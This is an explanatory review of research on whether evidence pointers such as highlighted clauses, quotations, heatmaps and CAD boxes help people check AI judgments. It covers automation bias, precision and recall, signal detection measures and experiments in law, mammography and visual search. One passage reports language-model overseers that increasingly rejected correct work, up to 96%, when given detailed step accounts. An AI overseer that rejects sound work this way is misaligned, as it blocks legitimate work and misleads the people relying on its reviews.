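# Do evidence pointers help people check AI judgments?

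## Evidence pointers, human checks and how they are measured

An evidence pointer is a mark that directs a person to a specific span of text, region of an image or step of a record as the basis of an AI judgment. For instance, a lawyer might ask an AI system whether a client may leave a contract early. The system answers yes and highlights a clause that lets either party terminate "for any reason upon two weeks written notice to the other Party". The quoted wording comes from a 2018 development agreement in *ACORD* (2025), a collection of clauses for legal drafting. The system's answer is an AI judgment, which is any answer, label, score or finding that a person has to accept or reject. Deciding whether it is right is the check. The verdict is the conclusion without the accompanying evidence, here "yes".

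Reading the highlighted clause takes seconds, but whether it settles the matter depends on the rest of the document. An amendment might suspend the right for two years, or a schedule might attach a fee to it. For *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), trained law students and lawyers labelled 510 contracts, some over a hundred pages long, for 41 kinds of clause. On average, a given kind took up about 0.25% of a contract. Highlighting the clause clearly saves reading, but its effect on the quality of the check is less clear.

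### Forms of pointer and how systems make them

The clause in the contract is a highlighted rationale, a stretch of the input that the system marks as grounds for its answer. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained output the positions of the first and last tokens (words or pieces of words) of the relevant text. Other methods score each word by its influence on the output, for example by altering the input slightly and recording how the output changes, and then highlight the highest-scoring words. Current language models can mark a rationale when prompted to, without special training. In *ContractEval* (2025), the models received a whole contract and an instruction to return only the sentences that answered a question, or to reply that there was no related clause.

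A citation with a quoted span copies the evidence from its source and puts it beside the answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that writes a claim, a document title and a quotation as one string of text. The software limits the quotation to wording that occurs in the retrieved document, so the model cannot invent a quotation, though it can still pick a misleading one.

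Evidence passages can come from a search of the source instead of from the model that gave the answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. The query combined the AI's answer with the name of the field it filled in, such as "Location of the study", and the reviewer saw the three highest-ranked paragraphs of the source article.

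In images, the pointer is usually a heatmap or a bounding box. A classifier may output a label, such as "faulty", without a location. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) explain in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* that a further algorithm then works out which areas contributed to the label and lays the result over the image. Different algorithms can produce very different results for the same classifier.

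All of these are normally support marks, which point to material that is said to back the judgment. An error mark instead points to a place where the AI judgment, or the work under review, may be wrong. A spell-checker's underline is a familiar example. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, class spell-checkers with collision warnings and patient monitors as alerting tools. Such tools flag whatever matches a rule or a learned pattern of problems. A second AI system can also produce error marks by criticising the output of the first.

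*ContractNLI* (2021) tests whether systems can decide if a contract entails a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and mark the spans that justify the decision. No single span can show that a contract does not mention something, so a judgment that it doesn't leaves nothing to point to.

Evidence pointers are older than language models. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the ImageChecker M1000. According to *Expanding Horizons*, it searched digitised mammograms for clusters of bright spots and for masses with radiating lines. Software of this type could then prompt radiologists to look there. In language processing, the benchmark paper *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) traces the use of rationales to 2007, when researchers began training text classifiers on passages that people had marked as their reasons. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016),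 the system itself had to select a few words of the input that were enough to reach nearly the same prediction as the whole. In 2022, GopherCite added verified quotations to free-form answers. Its developers reasoned that people can appraise a claim faster from a specific quotation than from a link to a page. Commercial tools now routinely do versions of this; the research assistant Elicit, for example, displays passages that match its answers.

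### What the model used and what the reviewer needs

The highlighted clause may not be the reason the system answered yes. DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale faithful if the model relied on it and plausible if people find it convincing, and a rationale can be one without being the other. To test reliance, they delete the marked words and run the model again. If *m*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its answer on the full text *x*, and *m*(*x* without *r*) is its confidence in that answer after the rationale *r* is removed, the difference between them is the rationale's comprehensiveness. A difference near zero means that the answer did not depend on the marked words. A companion test, sufficiency, measures whether the model can reach the answer from the marked words alone.

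Many pointers are not designed to be faithful to the model's reasons. GopherCite writes its answer first and then a quotation to go with it, and Menick and colleagues state that nothing in their method guarantees that the quotation describes why the model made the claim. BM25 has no access to the model at all. Because its query contains the answer, it searches for paragraphs that resemble that answer, even when the answer is wrong. Heatmaps and word scores are meant to show the model's reasons, but Sánchez (2026) describes them in *Augmentation or erosion?* as approximations computed after the prediction, and notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

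To accept the model's "yes", the lawyer needs to see every clause that bears on ending the contract, whether or not the model used it. Suppose the model relied on the termination clause and overlooked an amendment. A pointer that faithfully showed what the model used would highlight the termination clause but not the amendment. A keyword search might find the amendment, though it wouldn't show what the model relied on. Completeness therefore matters more than faithfulness when the lawyer is deciding whether to accept a single answer. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know whether the model will make a mistake on the next contract.

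Researchers judge how useful marks are to a reviewer by their precision, the share of marks that are relevant, and their recall, the share of relevant material that is marked. At a setting that caught 80% of the relevant clauses, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 had a precision of 44%, so more than half its marks pointed the lawyer to irrelevant text. These scores depend on expert labels, which can be incomplete. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the labels in the contract collection used for that test often left out relevant text for termination clauses in particular.

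### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching and judging for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and co-workers, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person accepts something wrong because the aid said it, as when the lawyer accepts the "yes" although the contract bars early exit. In an omission error, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it, as when the lawyer never reaches the amendment because nothing on that page was highlighted.

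Looking at the evidence doesn't always prevent errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people often make commission errors, in which they follow bad advice, without looking up the information that would expose it, but that some make these errors even after looking it up. Likewise, a lawyer can read a highlighted clause and still misjudge it.

In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint. Half had a monitoring aid, a simulated system rather than a learned model, that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could err but the instruments could not. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave directives that the instruments contradicted on another six. The aided students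 missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

Alberdi and colleagues object to words like "complacency" and "over-reliance" because they blame the operator and hide other causes. For example, false prompts take time to dismiss, so a person short of time may leave a search unfinished even without trusting the tool. It is safer to define the terms by results, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) do in *Human-AI Complementarity*, which covers their work on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. Over-reliance means that people do worse with the aid than without it on cases where the AI is wrong. Under-reliance means that people using the aid still give a wrong answer on cases where the AI is right. Only the definition of over-reliance involves a comparison with unaided work.

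Jain and colleagues acknowledge one remaining weakness. They sort cases by whether the final verdict was right, but a wrong verdict can come with accurate and useful quotations. A reviewer who does well on such a case may have followed the AI's evidence while rejecting its conclusion.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Skitka's aided students did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. Someone who looked only at these totals would have recommended the aid without learning about the missed events.

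In an invented example, a reviewer checks 100 AI judgments, 80 right and 20 wrong, without evidence pointers, and then checks a comparable batch with them.

| | Right judgments accepted (of 80) | Wrong judgments rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pointers | 60 (75%) | 16 (80%) | 76 |
| With pointers | 76 (95%) | 10 (50%) | 86 |

Accuracy rises by ten points even though the share of AI errors that the reviewer catches falls from 80% to 50%. The AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, so the gain on right judgments outweighs the loss on wrong ones. The more accurate the AI, the more overall accuracy can hide a drop in caught errors. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Per 100 judgments, sixteen fewer needless rejections may not make up for accepting six more false statements about when a client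 can leave a contract.

Something similar happened in an experiment by Irons and colleagues, who gave 162 people AI-extracted answers about science articles, about 30% of them deliberately wrong. Average accuracy was 85.7% for people who also got the full article, 83.1% for those who got three retrieved passages and 80.8% for those who got an explanation written by a language model. These differences were not statistically significant. But the people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, though only 70% or so were right, and they caught significantly fewer of the wrong ones than either other group. A questionnaire afterwards partly revealed this problem. The people with explanations put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 with the full article and 4.3 with passages), and across the whole sample, people who trusted it more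 also accepted more answers. Questions about the supporting material itself would not have revealed it, because all the groups rated the material about equally trustworthy and those ratings were unrelated to how often people accepted the answers.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Reporting the two rates separately leaves one question open. In the table the reviewer rejects fewer wrong judgments and also fewer right ones. Has the reviewer become worse at telling them apart, or merely readier to accept? Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a reviewer tells wrong judgments from right ones:

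d′ = z(rate of rejecting wrong judgments) − z(rate of rejecting right judgments)

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.25) is −0.67. A reviewer who rejects both sorts equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever the rejection rate. Response bias is a reviewer's general readiness to accept or reject, regardless of the case. A common measure of it is the criterion c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means a leaning towards rejection, and a positive c means a leaning towards acceptance. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes d′ as how different good and bad work look to the reviewer, and c as how much doubt the reviewer needs before rejecting.

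Without pointers, the reviewer in the table rejects 80% of wrong judgments and 25% of right ones, which gives d′ = 0.84 − (−0.67), or about 1.52 from unrounded z-scores, and c = −0.08. With pointers, the rates are 50% and 5%, so d′ = 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64 and c = 0.82. The pointers hardly change discrimination. Almost their whole effect is to make the reviewer accept judgments more readily, and telling the reviewer to be less suspicious might have done the same.

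Bias can also lead overseers to reject correct work. Chen and colleagues tested five language models, not people, as overseers of another model's recommendations, and attached increasingly detailed accounts of the steps supposedly taken. The overseers still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible one's rate of rejecting correct work rose from 58% to 96%.

Some studies count acceptances instead of rejections, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. Switching the count for the same set of decisions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. A more serious problem is that wrong judgments are usually scarce, so the detection rate rests on few trials. Skitka's study, for example, had six unannounced events per student. *Interacting with fallible AI* used a statistical model that reflects this imbalance as extra uncertainty in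 d′ and c, which point estimates alone would not show.

### Three views of what pointers do

On one view, pointers make checking easier, so people check more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. A second view is that pointers narrow the search. Müller and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they inspected images of chocolate moulds for faults, and found that highlights led them to spend less time on the rest of the mould. A third view is that the problem lies in the AI's verdict, so people should see the evidence without it. Jain and colleagues favour this approach, having found that search results and quotations alone did not produce over-reliance. The three views lead to different predictions about the lawyer checking the contract. If easier checking is what matters,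 the lawyer will use the time saved to look for exceptions. If the highlight narrows the search, the lawyer will stop at the highlighted clause. If the verdict is the problem, a lawyer who sees the same highlight without the word "yes" beside it should still ask whether the client can leave.

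## The case that pointers make checking cheaper and better

Suppose the lawyer has forty answers like this one to approve by the end of the day. Tracing one answer through a long contract takes a quarter of an hour, so checking them all would take ten hours. Since the AI is usually right, the lawyer will probably accept most of them unread. If a highlight beside each answer cut the check to two minutes, all forty would take an hour and twenty minutes, and the lawyer might well do it. On this view, people follow AI uncritically partly because checking takes more effort than it seems worth. A pointer that reduces the effort should therefore lead to more checking and fewer accepted errors.

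### Why people skip the check

Earlier experiments gave this view little support. People generally accepted a wrong AI answer at least as often when it came with an explanation as when they saw the answer alone. Researchers tended to attribute this to human psychology, suggesting that an explanation makes the AI seem more trustworthy or fixes its answer in the reader's mind. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued instead that people were choosing how to spend their effort. The idea comes from behavioural economics, in which people weigh the mental effort of a task against what they will gain from it, often without noticing.

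On this account, an explanation matters only if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task alone, and in many experiments it did not. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation broke the meal down into ingredients, but judging the ingredients took about as much effort as judging the meal. Other tasks were too easy for an explanation to save any effort. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of deciding whether a film review is favourable.

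Vasconcelos and colleagues make the argument in words, but a simple inequality captures most of it. A check is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check would put the error right, *L* is the loss from accepting an error and *C* is the cost of the check. A pointer lowers *C*. Time pressure raises it: Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence of the tool's clinical validation instead.

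The inequality also implies that people have less reason to check AI judgments as AI improves. If the error rate drops from 20% to 2%, a check has to take a tenth of the effort to be as worthwhile as before. A pointer that makes checking easy enough for people to check a mediocre system may therefore not be enough to get them to check a good one.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online workers. Each worker saw mazes with one start and four possible exits, and had to choose the exit that the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Some workers also saw the AI's route as a coloured line, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

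The researchers counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions. They call this over-reliance, but it is strictly a rate of commission errors, because no group solved the test mazes unaided. In the first study, with 340 people, the line made no detectable difference on small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), although they had predicted an effect on the medium ones. On the largest mazes (50 by 50), people with the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often overall.

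The second study is the best evidence that the effort of checking was responsible. In it, people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of a line. The directions contained the same kind of information but took far more work to follow, and people who had them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation.

In another study using the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. By the inequality, a reliable check of an AI that errs 20% of the time is worth ten cents at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

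The researchers also measured how much people valued the line. Workers chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice until it was close to the amount at which the worker had no preference. Workers gave up about 17 more credits for the line on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. They valued the line on medium mazes even though the first study had found no reduction in accepted errors there. People may want a pointer because it saves them effort, whether or not it helps them catch mistakes.

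The most striking result came from a small exploratory study in which the line changed colour after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But the colour change marks the error, so it requires a system that can detect where the route fails, and an AI that could do that would not normally have suggested the route.

Even the plain line is an unusually good pointer because it contains a complete proof. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the suggestion is right, whatever the rest of the maze looks like. The lawyer's highlighted clause offers no such guarantee, since an amendment forty pages later can override it. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations and did not test the more common kind of highlight, which picks out a few phrases or patches of an image. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers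 have few techniques whose output takes much less work to verify than the task itself, adding, "Maybe we need to build some." The maze results therefore support the view that pointers help by reducing the effort of checking when they show everything the check requires. They don't establish what people do with a pointer that is easy to check but shows only part of what they need.

### Search time and weighing time

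How much a pointer can save depends on what the reviewer spends time on. Checking time *T* has two parts, the time *S* spent searching for the relevant material and the time *W* spent weighing what it means:

*T* = *S* + *W*

A pointer mainly affects *S*. If it halves the search time, it saves *S*/2, which may be a large or small share of the total. The invented figures below show how much that share can vary across three checks that each take twenty minutes without help.

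| What the lawyer is checking | Search | Weighing | Total with search halved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date on which a long contract expires | 18 min | 2 min | 11 min | 45% |
| Whether the client may leave early | 10 min | 10 min | 15 min | 25% |
| Whether a late delivery was a "material breach" | 2 min | 18 min | 19 min | 5% |

Most of the work in solving a large maze is finding the route, so a line marking the route removes most of the work. A pointer to the words "material breach" removes little of a lawyer's work, because finding the words is only a small part of the problem.

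If a pointer cuts checking time by 20% and people weigh the evidence as carefully as before, search must have taken up at least 20% of the original time. If the saving is greater than *S*, people must have done less weighing. But the lawyer searches for two things: the clause that supports the answer, and anything that might override it. A highlight replaces only the first search. A shorter checking time could therefore mean that the lawyer found the clause sooner or that they stopped looking for amendments.

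### Faster checks and higher agreement

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues ran one of the early tests on text in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). They had built FactCC, a system that judges whether a sentence from an AI-written summary agrees with the news article it summarizes. FactCC is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. A variant also highlights the passage in the article that should support the sentence, and any words in the sentence that look mistaken. Because it marks support and errors together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

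The researchers took 100 sentences with their articles, half of them consistent and half not, and set the same task twice on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, once with the highlights and once without. Three people judged each sentence. The highlights cut the average working time from 225 to 178 seconds, or 21%. Agreement between the judges also rose. The measure was Fleiss' κ, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

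κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that judges agree no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. With highlights, κ rose from 0.157 to 0.253, which is still low. Kryściński and colleagues call this a 38% increase, but they seem to have divided the gain by the higher figure. Dividing by the starting value gives 61%.

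Higher agreement suggests higher accuracy if the judges make their mistakes independently. Under that assumption, if half the items are consistent and both kinds of mistake are equally common, a κ of 0.157 corresponds to judges who are right about 70% of the time, and a κ of 0.253 to about 75%.

But people who look at the same highlights may make the same mistakes. Suppose that each judge, in just under a third of cases, adopts whatever answer the highlights suggest, and that the highlights suggest the right answer 73% of the time, the accuracy of the model that produced them. The resulting κ is again about 0.253, yet the judges' overall accuracy rises only from 70% to 71%. Their accuracy rises to 79% when the highlights suggest the right answer but falls to 48% when they suggest the wrong one. The published figures are compatible with either explanation. Kryściński and colleagues had correct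 labels for all 100 sentences, so comparing accuracy with and without highlights could have helped show which explanation is right, but they reported only speed and agreement.

About 92% of the judges called the highlights in the article at least somewhat helpful, and 81% said the same of those in the summary sentence. Because seeing the highlights could have shaped these opinions, the researchers asked other judges to mark the evidence unaided. In 65% of cases, the model's highlight in the article fell entirely within the text that a judge had marked. The highlights were therefore reasonable on the whole, but in about a third of cases they included text that the judge had not marked.

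### Faster checks without higher accuracy

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, did compare accuracy. Their method, SymGen, is for text that a language model writes from structured data, such as a report on a basketball game written from a table of statistics. Instead of writing a number, the model writes a reference to the cell that contains it, and software fills in the value. When a reader hovers over the number, a label for the cell appears and the cell lights up in the table. More than 99% of the references pointed to the right cell, whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written them. Links made by searching the table for a matching number were right less than half the time.

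In the experiment, 60 online workers each judged four GPT-4 game summaries, two with links and two without. The researchers planted an error in each summary with 50% probability, by replacing one reference with another whose value was within two units of the original. Workers earned extra for correct answers. They took 1.98 minutes on average with links and 2.50 without, or about 20% less time. With links, they also found the task easier and felt slightly more confident (4.63 on a five-point scale, against 4.44), but they were no more likely to identify errors.

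Torroba Hennigen and colleagues do not find this surprising, since links do not change whether a text is correct. But it is disappointing for the view that people check better when checking takes less effort, because the conditions favoured the links. Every planted error was in a linked number, and hovering over the number revealed the problem. In a practice example, the text credited Stephen Curry with 38 points, but the label showed that 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage. People seem to have used the links to save time rather than to check more accurately. Because they were rewarded for accuracy, they may already have been checking carefully without the links.

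The result doesn't rule out a modest loss of accuracy either. Sixty people each judging two summaries per condition would have seen about 60 faulty summaries with links and 60 without. If they caught around 80% of the errors, the margin of error on the difference between conditions would be about 14 percentage points either way.

A more ambitious argument for SymGen is that its links also help readers check the text that has none. Shannon Shen, who co-led the project, suggests in MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses*, a university news article, that readers can concentrate on the parts they have more reason to worry about. For example, no single cell can confirm a summary's claim that a team collapsed in the final quarter. If links free up attention for such claims, they could improve accuracy as well as speed. The experiment could not show this, because the researchers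 planted no errors in unlinked text, so a reader could have done perfectly well by checking every number and skimming the rest.

### Shorter passages to read

The largest savings in checking effort come from a comparison between short highlights and citations to whole documents. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual order by choosing the evidence before writing the text. Google's Gemini model selects passages from the sources, groups them into planned sentences and then writes each sentence from its group, with those passages as the citation. This links the citation more closely to what the model used than in GopherCite, where the quotation is chosen after the answer. The link is still imperfect because the model can see the text around the passages as it writes.

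For answers to questions, the cited text averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for a method that cites entire documents. Crowdworkers judged whether the citations fully supported the text. The short highlights cut their average time from 59 to 35 seconds for answers and from 47 to 22 seconds for summaries of several documents. If the workers weighed the evidence equally carefully in both conditions, search took up at least 41% of the original time for answers and 53% for summaries. The corresponding minimum is about a fifth in the experiments on FactCC and SymGen.

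That condition may not hold. The two methods produced different texts, so the workers were not checking the same sentences with and without highlights. The highlights also narrowed the question, since deciding whether a short highlight supports a sentence is less work than deciding whether anything in a set of documents does. Neither task requires a search for contrary evidence.

Slobodkin and colleagues report the share of sentences that workers judged fully supported, but not how often the workers were right. For answers, that share rose from 87.6% with whole-document citations to 94.4% with highlights. For summaries, it fell from 89.3% to 79.9%. Of 109 sentences that workers judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the highlight or the one next to it. Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that this does little harm to fact-checking,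 because readers can go back to the full document. But the 22 seconds cover only the time needed to judge the highlight. Reading the surrounding text takes longer, and a reader who stops at the highlight may reject a sentence that the document supports.

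## The case that pointers narrow the reviewer's search

Stopping at the highlight can be reasonable. If the highlighted clause usually settles the question, a lawyer will usually find nothing more in the other ninety pages, and after a few dozen contracts may stop reading them. On the second view of pointers, they normally have this effect. They draw the reviewer's eye to one place and provide a reason to stop looking, so people find more of what the system marked and miss more of what it didn't. This can happen even when the mark is right, as with the termination clause and the unmarked amendment.

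More accurate pointers might even make the problem worse, because the more often the marked place is right, the less reason a reviewer has to look anywhere else. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where researchers can hide targets in pictures, leave some unmarked and count how many targets people miss.

### How a mark can end a search early

Part of the explanation is that pointers draw attention. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describe a theory in which the visual system ranks the parts of a scene by priority and attends to them in that order until the person finds the target or gives up. A bright box ranks high whatever it surrounds, so people tend to look there first even when they would rather not. Designers can't easily avoid this, because if a mark were too faint to attract the eye, the reader would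 have to search for it as well as the target.

This would do little harm if people still searched the rest of the picture as thoroughly, but they may give up sooner, as they already tend to do when targets are rare. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2005 experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but up to 30% when only 1% did. Later eye-tracking work found that when people missed a rare target, it was usually because they stopped searching before they had looked at it. People also wanted more evidence before reporting a rare target, which is a change in response bias, not in sensitivity.

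### Searching less of the picture

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested whether marks have this effect in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places on medical images. The study simulated such a system and used artificial images. In two experiments, 47 novices searched visual noise for a target letter among similar letters while a camera tracked their eyes. Some saw marks on 75% of the targets and 10% of the similar letters, and others searched without marks.

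In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. People with marks had a higher d′ overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people without marks missed equivalent ones. In the second experiment, the marks mainly helped people decide whether an item was a target. They neither clearly helped people overall nor clearly made them miss unmarked targets more often.

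In both experiments, people who were shown marks looked at a smaller share of the picture, but there was a clear increase in missed targets only in the first. Looking at less of the picture therefore doesn't prove that the marks did harm. If the targets are easy to find, a person may be able to skip empty areas safely.

Marks don't always shorten a search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how marks change where radiologists look. One such study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), found that marks on bowel scans drew readers to growths sooner but made them spend longer on the scans.

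### When targets are rare

Kunar and colleagues pasted an image of a cancer into normal mammograms and taught people without medical training to recognise it. One group of 24, who searched without an aid, missed 0.7% of cancers when half the mammograms contained one and 10.2% when 2% did.

Another 24 people searched with a simulated aid that drew a red box. At the 2% rate, they saw 5,000 mammograms, which contained 100 cancers in total. The box surrounded 60 of the cancers, appeared in the wrong place for 20 and did not appear for the other 20. It also appeared on about a quarter of the mammograms without cancer. The researchers told people that the box would probably highlight a cancer if there was one, but that it could be wrong or absent.

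| | Share of cancers | Missed with the aid | Missed by the unaided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 60% | 5.6% | |
| Box somewhere else | 20% | 14.8% | |
| No box | 20% | 25.8% | |
| All cancers | 100% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

The overall figure of 11.5% is an average weighted by the share of cancers in each row. The box nearly halved misses for the cancers it surrounded, but misses elsewhere cancelled out the gain. If the rates in the first three rows and the even split of the other cancers stayed the same, the box would have to surround about 69% of cancers for the aided group to do as well as the unaided one. But the rates might change, because people could rely more heavily on a better aid.

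The rise from 10.2% to 25.8% for cancers without a box was statistically significant, but boredom could also have contributed, because the aided group searched five times as many mammograms at the low rate, over several sessions.

People missed more cancers with no box than with a box in the wrong place. If the box did harm only by drawing attention away from the cancer, the opposite would be true. The difference may have been because a missing box was good evidence that there was nothing to find, so people could sensibly spend less time looking. Of the 3,750 mammograms without a box, 20 contained a cancer (about 0.5%), while 20 of the 1,250 with a box had a cancer outside it (1.6%). Response times fit this explanation. When there was no cancer, the aided group took an average of 0.67 seconds to dismiss a mammogram without a box and 0.75 seconds to dismiss one with a box, compared with 0.93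 seconds in the unaided group.

The pattern changed when people had to look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. Cancers again appeared in 2% of mammograms. A new group with boxes missed 3.0% of cancers inside a box, 16.3% when the mammogram had no box and 24.4% when the box was elsewhere. Misplaced boxes now led to more misses than no box, as attention capture would predict. Overall, this group missed about 10% of cancers, compared with 20% for a group without an aid.

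The miss rate was lower with the boxes, but false alarms were more common. The unaided group reported a mass in 13% of the mammograms that had none. The group with boxes reported one in 32% of the mass-free mammograms without a box and 47% of those with a box. Calculated from the group averages, d′ for cancers, a measure of discrimination, was about 2.0 without the boxes and 1.6 with them. The lower miss rate therefore seems to reflect a greater readiness to report a mass, not better discrimination.

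The box also affected how people judged the masses they noticed. They correctly classified 74% of the cancers they detected when there was no box, but only 60% when the box was somewhere else. Apparently, a cancer looked more harmless when it was outside the box. Kunar and Watson saw this effect in some but not all of their experiments.

### A message instead of a mark

If the problem were only that marks capture attention, it should disappear when the aid gives no location. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this by putting a message beside the mammogram and leaving the image unmarked. In four experiments, 152 people each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal mammograms.

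Flagged mammograms had the message "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In two experiments, unflagged mammograms had no message, and in the other two they had "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Across the experiments, people still missed more cancers when the aid had not flagged them. The gap was larger when every mammogram had a message, perhaps because an explicit "absent" discouraged searching more than no message did. The one exception was when "Cancer Likely" appeared only on flagged mammograms. People then missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

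On average, d′ did not differ significantly between flagged and unflagged mammograms, but response bias did. People were much less willing to report a cancer when a mammogram had no flag. They had some reason for this, since 18% of flagged mammograms contained a cancer and only 5% of unflagged ones did.

People still missed cancers even when the image had no mark on it, so attention capture cannot be the whole explanation. But Patterson and Kunar had no group without the aid. The gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers could mean that the messages helped people find flagged cancers, made them more likely to miss unflagged ones, or both. The gap therefore does not establish over-reliance.

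The version with the fewest misses overall showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious mammograms and nothing on the rest. Its definite wording produced a larger gap than tentative wording did, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to which aid is best.

### The better cue and the worse mistake

The same tension appears when a headset displays the marks. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people to search a room containing 48 objects for one they had just seen. They searched either unaided or with one of three cues in an augmented-reality display, which overlays images on the wearer's view. The cues were an arrow that continuously pointed to the object's supposed location, a small map with that location highlighted, and a picture of the object. For half the participants, the cue indicated the wrong object on 17% of trials.

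The researchers use a simple model of search time. If there are *n* objects to rule out, each takes time *T*, and confirming and reporting the target takes time *a*, then on average

unaided search time = *a* + *nT*/2

because people find the target about halfway through. A perfect arrow reduces this to *a* + *T*. The map adds the time needed to work out where a point on a plan lies in the room. The picture leaves people to search for a match, although an unusual colour or size may let them skip some objects.

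In an earlier experiment with perfect cues, the arrow cut search time from ten seconds to about five, while the map saved about four seconds and the picture about one. The researchers calculated that people using the arrow spent 4.6 of the remaining five seconds confirming and reporting the target. Once an arrow has removed the search, people can save little more time except by shortening the confirmation, which is the step that would expose a wrong arrow.

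With imperfect cues, the arrow and the map again helped more than the picture, overall and when the cue was right. But people were more likely to follow the most effective cue blindly when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues had predicted this from research on soldiers using a cue that was 85% reliable. An arrow in a headset helped the soldiers more than a handheld display when the cue was right and misled them more when it was wrong. Headset cues also made people less likely to notice important threats that the system had not marked.

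Whether the more compelling cue is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. Let *e* be its error rate, *b* its extra benefit over a weaker cue when both are right, and *k* its extra cost when both are wrong. The more compelling cue is better on average when

(1 − *e*) × *b* > *e* × *k*

At an error rate of 17%, *k* can be almost five times as large as *b* before the advantage disappears. At 2%, it can be 49 times as large. However, people may check a more reliable cue less often, so *k* may grow as *e* falls. The benefit may also be a few seconds saved while the harm is a missed cancer or a bad contract, in which case *k* may be more than 49 times as large as *b*.

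### Changing the marks or the instructions

One possible remedy is to make people search before they see any marks. Kunar (2022) compared this with showing the marks from the start in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Twenty people tried both methods on sets of mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer. They missed 21% of cancers when they searched first and 29% when they saw the marks from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. But when a mark correctly surrounded the cancer, delaying it raised misses from 6% to 11%, possibly because people were reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

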